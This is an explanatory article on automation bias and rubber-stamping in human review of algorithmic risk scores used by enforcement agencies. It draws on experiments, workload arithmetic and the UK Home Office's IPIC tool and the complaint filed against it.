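# Automation bias and rubber-stamping in human review of AI risk scores in regulatory enforcement

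## Risk scores, reviewers and how deference is measured

Regulatory agencies oversee far more firms, tax returns and trades than their staff can examine, and many now use algorithms to choose where to look first. The algorithm gives each case a risk score, which is a number, rank or category that predicts a breach of the law or some harm. A high score flags the case, and an official, called the reviewer, accepts or rejects the flag before the agency inspects, audits or fines anyone. Agencies usually present the reviewer as the safeguard against the algorithm's mistakes.

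Human review of risk scores works as a safeguard only if reviewers sometimes disagree with the score, and do so in the right cases. They may fail to because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. They may also rubber-stamp outputs, approving them as a matter of routine, for whatever reason, so that review changes almost nothing. Staff can also make the opposite mistake and set aside a score that was better than their own judgement.

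### From data to an enforcement action

In *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (December 2024), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, defines regulatory enforcement as agencies "detecting, investigating, and prosecuting potential violations of the laws they administer". The tasks ACUS lists for algorithms mostly come early in that process: monitoring compliance, spotting likely breaches, choosing subjects for inspection or audit, and gathering evidence. A risk score therefore usually determines whom the agency examines, and only indirectly whom it punishes. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, count audits and investigations as enforcement whether or not a penalty follows, and note that an investigation can significantly harm a firm that later clears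 its name.

They describe how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, uses algorithms to find possible cases. Suppose a drug company's share price jumps on news that a regulator has approved its product, and somebody bought heavily the day before. The company has to announce such events in a public filing. SEC analysts pool these filings and run software that sorts them by type of event, such as a takeover, a chief executive's dismissal or a drug approval. Another algorithm then flags the filings and events that may deserve investigation.

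The first reviewer, an examiner, reads the results and decides whether trading in the company's stock warrants a closer look. If it does, the examiner prepares a request to brokers for records of who traded, when, at what price, and whether they bought or sold. Staff have to decide which brokers to ask and how far back the records should go. The SEC then runs the records through two more tools, using ARTEMIS to look for serial insider traders and ATLAS to look for first-time ones.

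The SEC trains its ATLAS model on traders who lost money on a trade and then applies it to traders who made money. This assumes that over time honest winners behave much like losers, so a winner whose trading looks different stands out. The model therefore identifies trades that are unusual. Whether a trade was unlawful depends on facts that the trading records may not contain, such as whom the trader knew and what that person told them. An official has to make that judgment before a full investigation starts, and neither tool can start one alone.

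If the investigation leads to charges, the trader can contest them. But the appeal comes late and concerns the charge, so the flag that began the case may never come up. ACUS, whose recommendations do not bind agencies, advises them to say, when they notify someone of an action, whether an algorithm provided a meaningful basis for it, and to give people a way to complain about the tool's use or results.

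Environmental and tax enforcement follow the same process with different data. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a study for ACUS, describes a trial model that the Environmental Protection Agency built with the University of Chicago to choose which facilities to inspect under the federal hazardous-waste law. The agency credits the model with a 47% improvement in detecting violations. That figure measures the targeting, not how often inspectors would follow the model's choices. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA, 2025) audited the AI models that two Internal Revenue Service (IRS) divisions use to select tax returns, and particular issues within returns, for examination. One division deals with large businesses and the other with small businesses and the self-employed.

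### How common the tools have become

The 2020 study that Engstrom and Ho helped lead found 157 uses of AI across 64 US federal agencies. Karanicolas recounts that two years later, a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found more than 1,200 current and planned uses. The latest governmentwide inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

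Estimates of this growth differ. Government Executive puts the rise over 2024 at 105%, from a base of 1,757, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, which implies a base of about 2,130. Their counts of reporting agencies also differ (56 against 41). Part of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 in a year, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that this was due to a change in reporting, with no major change in what NASA did. The inventory also includes pilots, projects not yet deployed and retired tools, about 9% of the total, but excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The figures clearly show growth, but they are not reliable enough to conclude that use has risen 23-fold since 2020.

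They are even less useful for counting risk scores in enforcement. Brookings finds that 86 uses at the Department of Homeland Security and 170 at the Department of Justice support law enforcement, but that category ranges from facial recognition to case management, and much of it has nothing to do with regulated firms. Agencies classed 445 uses across government as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. None of these totals shows how many tools produce a score for a reviewer or what the reviewer does with it.

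The growth is easiest to see in tax. The IRS has used some AI for audit selection for many years (GAO, 2026). PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* reports that GAO counted 126 AI applications at the agency, 61% of them still in development, up from 10 in August 2022. GAO could publish details of only 57.

### Following a score too readily, and other ways to go wrong

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, define automation bias as the human tendency to overly accept an automated system's suggestions. Engstrom and Ho speak of people who "unreasonably defer" to automated outputs over time. The words "overly" and "unreasonably" mean that both definitions require a judgement about whether the deference was excessive. An inspector does not show automation bias by following a sound score after a sensible check, or by following a wrong score when nothing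 in the file could have revealed the error.

The idea of automation bias predates modern AI. Laux and Ruschemeier note that researchers documented it in aviation, where crews supervise systems that are right nearly all the time, so checking them seems like wasted effort on nearly every flight. The aviation research distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt. For example, a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a warning light signals a fire, even though the other instruments look normal. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when nobody notices a reading drifting out of range because no alarm sounds.

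In enforcement, an official makes an error of commission by opening an audit because the return has a high score, even though the taxpayer's file already explains the odd figure. An auditor who checks the deduction the model flagged but overlooks undeclared income two lines below makes an error of omission. Errors of omission can also involve whole firms, since a breach that the tool never flags may never reach a reviewer.

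Laux and Ruschemeier write that many researchers understand automation bias as a lapse or misplacement of attention, to which technical, psychological, social and normative causes can all contribute. Rubber-stamping can happen without automation bias. A reviewer with 200 flags to clear in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each, and may approve nearly everything even if they think the tool is poor. So may a reviewer whose manager has ordered staff to follow the score, or one who has to write a page of reasons for every rejection but none for an approval. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that in October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop, where a person must approve a machine's output before it takes effect, "untenable" because of cuts. The official's complaint was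 about resources and did not involve trust in the machine. Karanicolas finds the arrangement unsatisfactory as a safeguard because review is not always meaningful.

The distinction matters in practice because a warning about automation bias may help an official who trusts the tool too much, but does nothing for one who has two minutes per case. Yet the agency's records look alike for both officials, showing a long list of approvals.

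Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm outperforms one's own judgement. Reviewers are right to set aside a bad score, so an inspector who ignores the model's list and visits the businesses they usually suspect shows algorithm aversion only if following the list would have uncovered more breaches.

Selective adherence means following a score when it fits one's existing beliefs and discounting it when it does not. An overall rejection rate can hide this. For example, a tool might flag 500 family-run restaurants and 500 chain restaurants, and be wrong equally often about both. An inspector who thinks that chains cut corners rejects 15% of the flags on family restaurants and 5% of those on chains. The overall rejection rate is 10%, but a flagged family restaurant is three times as likely as a flagged chain to escape a visit. An evaluator can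 detect the pattern only by splitting the figures by group and confirming that a difference in the tool's accuracy does not justify the gap.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

The most common evidence about review is the override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that reviewers reject. It is easy to collect because case-management software often records it. A very low rate does not by itself prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, because the tool may rarely be wrong. If a tool is right 98 times in 100, ideal reviewers would override 2% of its recommendations. But if the tool is right only 70 times in 100, reviewers who override 2% are letting most of its mistakes through.

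The override rate becomes informative beside the tool's error rate. Let *N* be the number of recommendations, *r* the share that reviewers override and *e* the share that is wrong. There are *eN* errors to catch and *rN* overrides to catch them with. Each override can remove at most one error, so reviewers catch at most *rN* of the *eN* errors. Divide one by the other, and *N* drops out:

share of errors caught ≤ *r*/*e*

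Suppose a system raises 1,000 flags, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers override 10. The override rate *r* is 1% and the error rate *e* is 10%, so reviewers catch at most *r*/*e*, or 10%, of the wrong flags. Even if all 10 overrides are correct, 90 wrong flags go through. This limit holds regardless of what the reviewers were thinking or how long they spent on each file.

It is a ceiling, and real reviewers will usually fall below it, because some of their overrides will hit flags that were right. Write *p* for the share of overrides that are correct. The share of errors caught is then *pr*/*e*. Each mistaken override also turns a right recommendation into a wrong decision, so the share of wrong decisions after review is *e* + *r*(1 − 2*p*). If both kinds of mistake count equally, review improves on the tool only when more than half of the overrides are correct. With the same 1,000 flags and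 ten overrides:

| Overrides that hit a wrong flag | Errors caught | Right flags rejected | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10% | 0 | 90 |
| 5 of 10 | 5% | 5 | 100 |
| 1 of 10 | 1% | 9 | 108 |

The bottom row shows the result to expect from a reviewer who picks flags at random, since one flag in ten is wrong. Without review there would be 100 wrong decisions, slightly fewer than with this reviewer.

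A low *r*/*e* shows that most errors got through, but a high *r*/*e* does not show that reviewers caught them. Once *r* reaches *e*, the bound is 100% and carries no information. The bound also covers only the recommendations that reviewers see. If the tool passes on only the cases it flags, *N* excludes the breaches it failed to flag.

Estimating *e* is harder because it depends on what counts as a wrong flag. One definition counts every false positive, meaning a flagged case that turns out to be compliant when inspected. If the hit rate, the share of inspections that find a breach, is 40%, then *e* is 60%, and an override rate of 1% means that reviewers caught at most 1.7% of the errors. This definition is unfair to reviewers, because a firm that resembles past offenders in every recorded respect is worth inspecting even if it turns out to be clean, and nobody reading the file could have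 known that it was. A stricter definition counts a flag as wrong only when information within the reviewer's reach contradicted it. This gives a smaller *e* and so a higher upper bound on the share of errors caught. Anyone who quotes *r*/*e* should therefore state which definition they used.

Both definitions require the agency to collect outcomes. TIGTA recommended that the IRS use examination results in monitoring and refining its selection models, and an agency could estimate *e* from records of that kind. An agency does not normally inspect firms whose flags its reviewers rejected, so even a complete record of inspections lacks outcomes for them. To learn whether those overrides were right, the agency would have to inspect some of those firms anyway.

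### Measuring deference directly

Override rates come from the end of the process. Researchers who want to know how far a score moved someone's judgement need to know where that judgement stood beforehand. The standard design asks for a first estimate, shows the advice, asks for a final estimate and then computes

(final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an inspector first estimates the risk of a breach at 40 out of 100, the tool gives a score of 80, and the inspector settles on 70. The inspector has moved 30 points out of a possible 40, or 0.75. Zero means the inspector ignored the advice, and one means the inspector fully adopted it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice and unstable when they are close. A high value, like a low override rate, is not bad in itself. If the tool is much more accurate than the inspector, 0.75 may be too low.

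The measure also needs that first estimate, and an official who opens a file with the score already on the screen never forms one. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, an opinion piece on the Department of Homeland Security, calls independent review of an AI output a myth, arguing that nobody can unsee the output. That claim may be too strong, but the difficulty it describes explains why the measure comes mostly from experiments, where the researcher controls what people see and when.

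The main difficulty in a working agency is finding a fair comparison. Engstrom and Ho give an example from the Social Security Administration, which offered its staff a tool called Insight that flags possible errors in draft decisions on disability benefits. Internal studies indicated that employees who used Insight found more errors and worked faster than those who did not. But use was voluntary, so keener employees may have been more likely to use it, and the difference might have appeared without the tool. An enforcement agency that lets inspectors choose whether to consult a risk score would have the same problem.

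A natural experiment tests whether recommendations influence reviewers by using a change that the reviewers did not choose. For example, an agency may alter its algorithm so that similar cases get one recommendation in May and another in June. If decisions shift along with the recommendation, the recommendation probably moved them. Researchers can also use a score cut-off. Firms that score 69 and 70 are practically alike, so if only the second group gets a flag, a jump in inspections at 70 is the effect of the flag. Natural experiments are attractive because the evidence comes from real officials deciding real cases, but something else, such as a new manager or a political instruction, may have changed in the same week as the algorithm.

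A randomised trial removes that doubt because the researcher randomly assigns which reviewers see a score, or which cases carry one. Engstrom and Ho propose a similar step in routine administration, with agencies reserving a random set of cases for officials to decide by hand. These would provide a continuing baseline for comparison with decisions made with the machine's help. Their aim is to test the tool, but the reserved cases would also show how differently officials decide when they have no score to follow.

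Planting errors comes closest to measuring the share of wrong scores that reviewers catch, for which *r*/*e* gives only a bound. A tester adds cases with known answers and deliberately wrong scores to the reviewers' queue and counts how many they catch. The tester knows which scores are wrong, so *e* does not have to be estimated. If reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 20%, give or take about 11 percentage points for chance. The test can overstate detection if the planted errors are cruder than the ones a real model makes, or if staff know that a test is running and look harder than usual. In a live system, the agency must also remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them, or it could audit a taxpayer because of a deliberately wrong score.

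The designs also differ in how much they can show about causes. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that automation bias is hard to prove in any given oversight system, not least because for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased outcome would have been. An experimenter can partly address this by changing one thing at a time. Giving some reviewers more cases than others tests whether time pressure produces agreement. An experimenter can also test whether people defer to machines as such by showing everyone the same advice and telling half of them that it came from a colleague.

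## Do officials trust a score because a machine produced it?

If officials show automation bias, meaning they defer to a risk score because an algorithm produced it, they should defer less to the same advice from a person. Researchers can test this by changing only the stated source of the advice. If people follow the advice equally often in both cases, they may still be deferring too much, but not because it came from a machine.

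Psychologists who studied automation in aviation and healthcare argued that people deferred to automated systems both because they saw them as inherently superior and because they were reluctant to do the mental work of checking. Reluctance to check would favour any ready-made advice, so if people defer more to machines than to human advisers, the main reason would have to be the belief that machines are better. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people do so in public administration. They point out that earlier experiments with risk scores in US criminal justice had compared people who saw a score with people who saw no advice at all. That comparison cannot show whether people were influenced by the score because an algorithm produced it or would have been influenced just as much by a human expert's number.

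### The school board experiments

Participants in the three Dutch experiments played members of a secondary school's board. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and each participant had to choose one whose contract would end. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

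The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose between the score and the evaluation. "Following the score" meant ending the contract of the teacher with the 4.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the score when an algorithm produced it | Followed the score when consultants produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
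| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The citizens were plausible decision-makers because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers with no professional certificate. About nine in ten citizens rejected the score, whatever its source. With both citizen samples pooled, the odds of following the algorithm were 1.07 times the odds of following the consultants (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.48). The algorithm label could have lowered the share who followed the score by up to about two percentage points or raised it by up to about four. The experiments therefore rule out a large preference for the algorithm among these participants, but not a small one.

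The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants (odds ratio 0.54, interval 0.34 to 0.83). They took the survey weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had flagged benefit claims with an algorithm that used nationality as one of its criteria, and staff had then reviewed the flagged claims by hand. The authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. When asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm, a third of the civil servants brought up the scandal unprompted.

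Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' wariness to the scandal. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and no longer statistically significant. That fits their explanation, but the group is too small to detect a gap of that size reliably, and people who follow such news may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

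In the three experiments, the word "algorithm" did not make participants more likely to follow the score. The experiments cannot show whether rejecting the score was wise, because the task had no correct answer. A participant who believed the 95% accuracy figure had a fair reason to follow the score over one personnel officer's remarks.

### Following the score when it fits

The same experiments also tested for selective adherence, which means following a score more readily when it matches a stereotype. In March 2020, half the participants saw three teachers with typical Dutch surnames. For the other half, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background. If participants adhered selectively, El Amrani should lose the contract more often than a teacher with a typical Dutch surname and the same score. The analysis covered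 the 792 participants of Dutch descent.

Participants ended El Amrani's contract more often than that of the teacher with a Dutch name (12.3% against 8.6%), but the result is fragile. It was significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance (p = 0.042, against 0.083 on a two-sided test), and it lost significance when they removed participants who had misread the task. When they repeated the design with civil servants, the difference reversed, with 5.0% ending El Amrani's contract and 8.3% ending the other teacher's.

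| Participants and source of the score | Followed it for a Dutch name | Followed it for a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Nearly all of the citizens' bias appeared when the score came from consultants. When it came from an algorithm, the name made a difference of one percentage point. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice, because the effect of the name did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.147). But they acknowledge that this comparison had limited statistical power, so the result does not show that the effects are equal. The results for algorithmic advice alone give hardly any support for selective adherence.

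Three explanations could account for the reversal among civil servants. Professional training might protect them from prejudice, although research on discrimination by trained officials makes that doubtful. They may have wanted to look fair, since a panel with links to the government had invited them. Or the scandal may have made them more careful, the explanation Alon-Barkat and Busuioc favour. The survey does not show whether the civil servants had sincerely changed or only wanted to look fair, or how long either effect would last.

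Evidence from real courts gives some support to selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where a 2011 reform required risk scores in pretrial release decisions. Judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants. Because these were real cases, the defendants may also have differed in ways that the judges could see and the score did not capture.

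Besides any prejudices, an inspector has professional beliefs about which trades cut corners and what suspicious accounts look like, and may judge a score against them. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, studied professional beliefs with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose which of two locations to cover to cut off the suspects' escape. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

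The researchers had asked officers beforehand which location police experience would suggest. For the robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because people who rob cash machines usually flee in fast cars. The researchers then randomly varied whether the system recommended that location or the other, and whether it added an explanation.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the officers' trust averaged about 5.3 when the recommendation matched professional judgement and 4.9 when it did not. The difference was small but statistically significant. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of choosing the recommended location, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 62%. Explanations had no detectable effect on trust.

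Selten and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports what one already thinks, and as evidence against automation bias. But no officer received advice from a human, so the experiment cannot show whether officers trusted the advice differently because it came from a machine. Officers also gave more than moderate trust to recommendations that went against their judgement. The confirmation bias interpretation is open to doubt too. Two sources that agree are better evidence than one, so an officer who trusts a recommendation less because it contradicts years of experience may be reasoning well.

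Either way, reviewers who question only the scores that surprise them will miss errors that look normal. Selten and colleagues find this especially worrying because AI systems tend to reproduce the errors and biases of past human decisions, which reviewers are likely to share.

### Newer experiments, and one that points the other way

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment that compared the effects of machine and human advice on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. The cadet then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

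Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, not a significant difference. A note about how well the source had been tested mattered more. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when told the source was well tested and in 4.6% when told it was not. Reviewers should respond this way if the note is true, but an agency could exploit the same tendency by overstating its model's accuracy.

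Kahn and colleagues also compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. In rounds where the picture contained enough information to check the answer, they estimated the chance of following wrong AI advice at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. They suggest that military training explains the difference but say they cannot prove it. The public also took the test earlier, in 2022, before three years of wider exposure to AI tools.

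A larger experiment did find that people deferred more to a machine than to a colleague, but only for one kind of mistake. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI grader had. A checklist stated which of the student's five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair mark. The work deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

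When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if the 5 was attributed to a colleague, and 1.59 points if it was attributed to an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

A harsh mark resembles a false positive, because both are machine errors that count against someone who did nothing to deserve them. If the result carried over to enforcement, reviewers would let a machine's unjustified flag stand more readily than a colleague's. That matters, but the AI label accounted for little of the teachers' error. A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been 3 points off. Teachers were already about 1.4 points off with a colleague's mark, despite a checklist that gave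 the answer away, and the AI label added 0.3. Some of the remaining error may have come from reluctance to move far from a mark already on the page, although the experiment had no group that graded without one.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see a machine that marks harshly as competent and so leave its mark unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both versions. The results may differ from those of the Dutch experiments partly because the studies measured responses differently. Board members could only follow a score or reject it, and nine in ten rejected it, whereas a mark out of ten can show a small influence.

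Teachers and cadets do quite different work from inspectors and auditors. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) studied 549 Dutch inspectors in *Automation and discretion*, but they examined how automation affects the way inspectors enforce and did not vary the source of any advice. In July 2026 the UK's College of Policing was recruiting for *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, a ten-minute survey experiment open to investigators and fraud risk analysts. The target is at least 120 responses, or about 24 for each version of the survey. With groups that small, results for two versions would have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

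### What a survey leaves out

In the Dutch school experiments, the evidence against the score appeared beside it in a table, and the Greek teachers had a checklist. A reviewer of a tax return, however, has to look for the detail that contradicts the flag. Automation bias includes failing to look, but these studies test only whether people disregard contrary evidence placed in front of them. The police officers could draw on their own experience, but nothing in their scenario showed that a recommendation was wrong, so accepting one was not necessarily a lapse.

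The experiments were also brief, and trust in a machine may take months to build. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with tools that were consistently accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well. An inspector who has seen 500 correct flags in a row may treat the next one differently from a volunteer who sees a fictional score for the first time.

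The hypothetical cases also lacked most of the conditions of real work. Participants had no queue of other files and no supervisor who would ask about a rejected flag, and nobody would suffer if they were wrong. Agreeing with the machine saved little or no effort, because a board member had to name a teacher and an officer had to pick a location either way. The cadets did face a time limit but still showed no preference for the machine. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides some evidence from real casework. In its randomised trial, child protection workers used an algorithm's predictions without mechanically following them.

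Given these results, a strong, general faith in machines is unlikely to explain why some reviews change almost nothing. The Dutch surveys, in which nine in ten respondents rejected the score, don't show how often an agency's reviewers should be expected to override one, because the researchers showed only scores that other evidence contradicted. Most flags in a real queue may have nothing obvious against them. But if officials reject a plainly doubtful score in a survey and approve a similar one at work, the cause is probably something about their working conditions, such as the time available, the paperwork for a rejection or a manager's expectations. Researchers have begun to vary such conditions. *Value alignment in the public sector*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a 2026 survey experiment that assigns front-line officials to scenarios with bureaucratic, innovative or participatory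 management and measures how far they rely on an AI's recommendation in each.

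## When agreeing takes less work than disagreeing

Reviewers can rubber-stamp risk scores even when they don't trust the tool. Approving may be the only way to get through the day's files, and wrongly rejecting a score may get a reviewer into trouble that approving one never would.

### Sixty cases in 450 minutes

Take an invented reviewer who has to clear 60 flagged cases in a working day of 450 minutes. Reading a file and deciding on it takes 12 minutes, while accepting the flag without opening the file takes one. If the reviewer reads *x* files and accepts the rest unread, the day's work fits only if

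12*x* + (60 − *x*) ≤ 450

This gives *x* ≤ 35.5. The reviewer can read at most 35 files and must accept the other 25 unread.

Paperwork for rejections further reduces the number of files a reviewer can read. Suppose the agency requires a written justification for each rejection, each justification takes 15 minutes to write, and the reviewer rejects four flags. The writing takes an hour, which leaves time to read only 30 files. Each error the reviewer writes up leaves less time to look for others.

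The same arithmetic shows what happens as the queue grows. Assume that one flag in ten is wrong, that reading a file always exposes a wrong flag, and that the reviewer picks files to read at random. Each rejection still takes 15 minutes to write up.

| Cases per day | Files read | Wrong flags in the queue | Wrong flags caught, on average | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 3 | 3.0 | 10% |
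| 60 | 31 | 6 | 3.1 | 5.2% |
| 120 | 26 | 12 | 2.6 | 2.2% |
| 240 | 16 | 24 | 1.6 | 0.7% |

With 240 cases a day, the reviewer overrides fewer than 1% of the flags and lets 93% of the errors through, even though they catch every wrong flag in the files they read. Real reviewers would do better than the one in the table if they could tell from a summary which files to read, and worse if they missed errors in the files they read.

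### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to choose the next enforcement step for people subject to immigration control. Campaigners and lawyers used freedom-of-information requests to obtain redacted training guides, which show in some detail what a caseworker has to do to agree or disagree with the tool.

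*Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by the campaign group Privacy International, identifies six sets of rules in the guides. One is for preparing people for removal from the country. Another, for staff at the centres where migrants on bail must report, covers voluntary departure, emergency travel documents and detention when the person next reports. A third recommends sharing someone's details with other public bodies, which may then charge the person for health care or stop their benefits.

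IPIC applies fixed rules to include or exclude cases, then ranks the results by priority. Its output is not quite a risk score, because it does not predict who will break the law. But a 2021 official inspection report described it as a triage tool for assessing how removable immigration offenders were and how much harm they posed, and a caseworker using it is in much the same position as an inspector with a list of flagged firms.

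The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a user guide for staff who deal with people reporting on bail, sets out the steps. The caseworker selects a region, one or more enforcement actions and a range of reporting dates, and can narrow the search by nationality or reporting centre. IPIC then returns a list of recommended cases. Each case opens on the person's details and has further tabs on matters such as vulnerability and barriers to removal. The Home Office instructs caseworkers to check these tabs and the department's main case systems, especially the notes, before they decide.

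The caseworker can accept the recommendation by clicking "accept" and then confirming, without giving a reason. To reject it, they have to tick at least one reason from a list. They have to write an explanation only if they choose "reason not listed", although the guide describes a written reason as desirable for every rejection.

Privacy International correctly says that staff must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, though the explanation may just mean ticking a single box. Accepting also creates work, because the caseworker then has to book the action in Atlas, one of the main case systems. If the caseworker has read the file properly, rejecting may take no longer than accepting.

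The larger difference is that a caseworker has to read at least some of the file to give an honest reason for rejecting a case, but can accept one without reading anything. The instruction to check the main case systems is clear, but the screen still lets a caseworker who ignores it accept the case, which corresponds to the one-minute option in the invented example. Asking for a reason either way would remove the difference on the screen, though a caseworker in a hurry could still tick a box without reading the file.

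Caseworkers have a limited time to change their decision on a recommendation. Under the rules for removals, digital reporting, reporting centres and tracing people who have absconded, they have five days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. The periods differ under other rules. For failed applicants to the EU Settlement Scheme, decisions take effect when the next weekly batch of recommendations arrives.

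Privacy International argues that allowing more time to reverse a rejection than an acceptance discourages scrutiny. The effect on a caseworker's first decision is hard to predict, since a rejection that can be reversed for longer might also feel safer to make. The effect on correcting mistakes is clearer, because a caseworker who wrongly rejects enforcement action has four times as long to reverse the decision in IPIC as one who wrongly accepts it. The difference may have an operational reason, since an accepted action has to go ahead at some point, while a rejected case can wait.

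Supervision may influence caseworkers more than the screen does. Under the rules for sharing details with other bodies, managers check a sample of accepted and rejected cases. A notice in the training guide asks them to tell the team that maintains the rules if "too many cases have been rejected", but it gives no number. This could be ordinary quality control, because repeated rejections may mean that a rule is faulty, and the Home Office says elsewhere in its guides that it collects rejection reasons to find problems in the rules and data. But caseworkers who know that managers report high numbers of rejections have a reason to reject fewer cases.

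### The Home Office's defence and the complaint

The Home Office set out its position in 2024, when Privacy International challenged its refusal to release more documents. According to the *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection and freedom-of-information law in the UK, the department said that IPIC only makes recommendations, was not trained on data, and involves no profiling. The department also said that a member of staff considers each recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject any they find inappropriate, and that there were no targets for how many to accept or reject.

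The department also said that accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in the main case system, and the user guides support this. The extra step gives caseworkers another chance to notice a mistake, although someone who accepted a case without reading it may also enter the action without reading it.

The denial of targets answers only part of the concern. Privacy International asked in *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024) what would stop officials from rubber-stamping when they faced demanding targets and backlogs. An agency can let staff accept or reject whatever they like and still require 60 decisions a day. In the invented example, that requirement alone forces the reviewer to accept 25 cases unread.

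The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC and let the department withhold the remaining passages. The ruling concerned only what the public could see. The Commissioner did not test how caseworkers carried out the review or decide whether it was thorough enough to satisfy data protection law.

Privacy International brought that question to the same regulator on 18 August 2025. It argued that the design of IPIC encourages rubber-stamping, particularly while the department is clearing backlogs, and that the review may be too superficial to count legally as human involvement. It also criticised the guides for telling caseworkers where to look but not how to weigh what they find. A lawful decision to detain someone, for example, requires an official to consider how soon removal could happen, the person's vulnerabilities and any risk to the public. In a statement published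 with the complaint, lawyers for people affected by the tool said that officials sometimes accept its recommendations without giving reasons. Officials do not have to enter reasons on the acceptance screen, so the lack of them does not show whether the officials had read the files.

The complaint's one piece of evidence about staff behaviour comes from the Home Office's evaluation of the IPIC pilot, which found that staff accepted more cases than under the previous process. Privacy International takes this as a sign of the risk of rubber-stamping, but acceptances would also rise if the rules picked out more suitable cases. The evaluators also recommended changing the list of rejection reasons because staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often, so at least some staff had objections that the designers had not foreseen. Without an override rate and an error rate, we cannot use the *r*/*e*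 bound to work out how many of IPIC's mistakes caseworkers could have caught.

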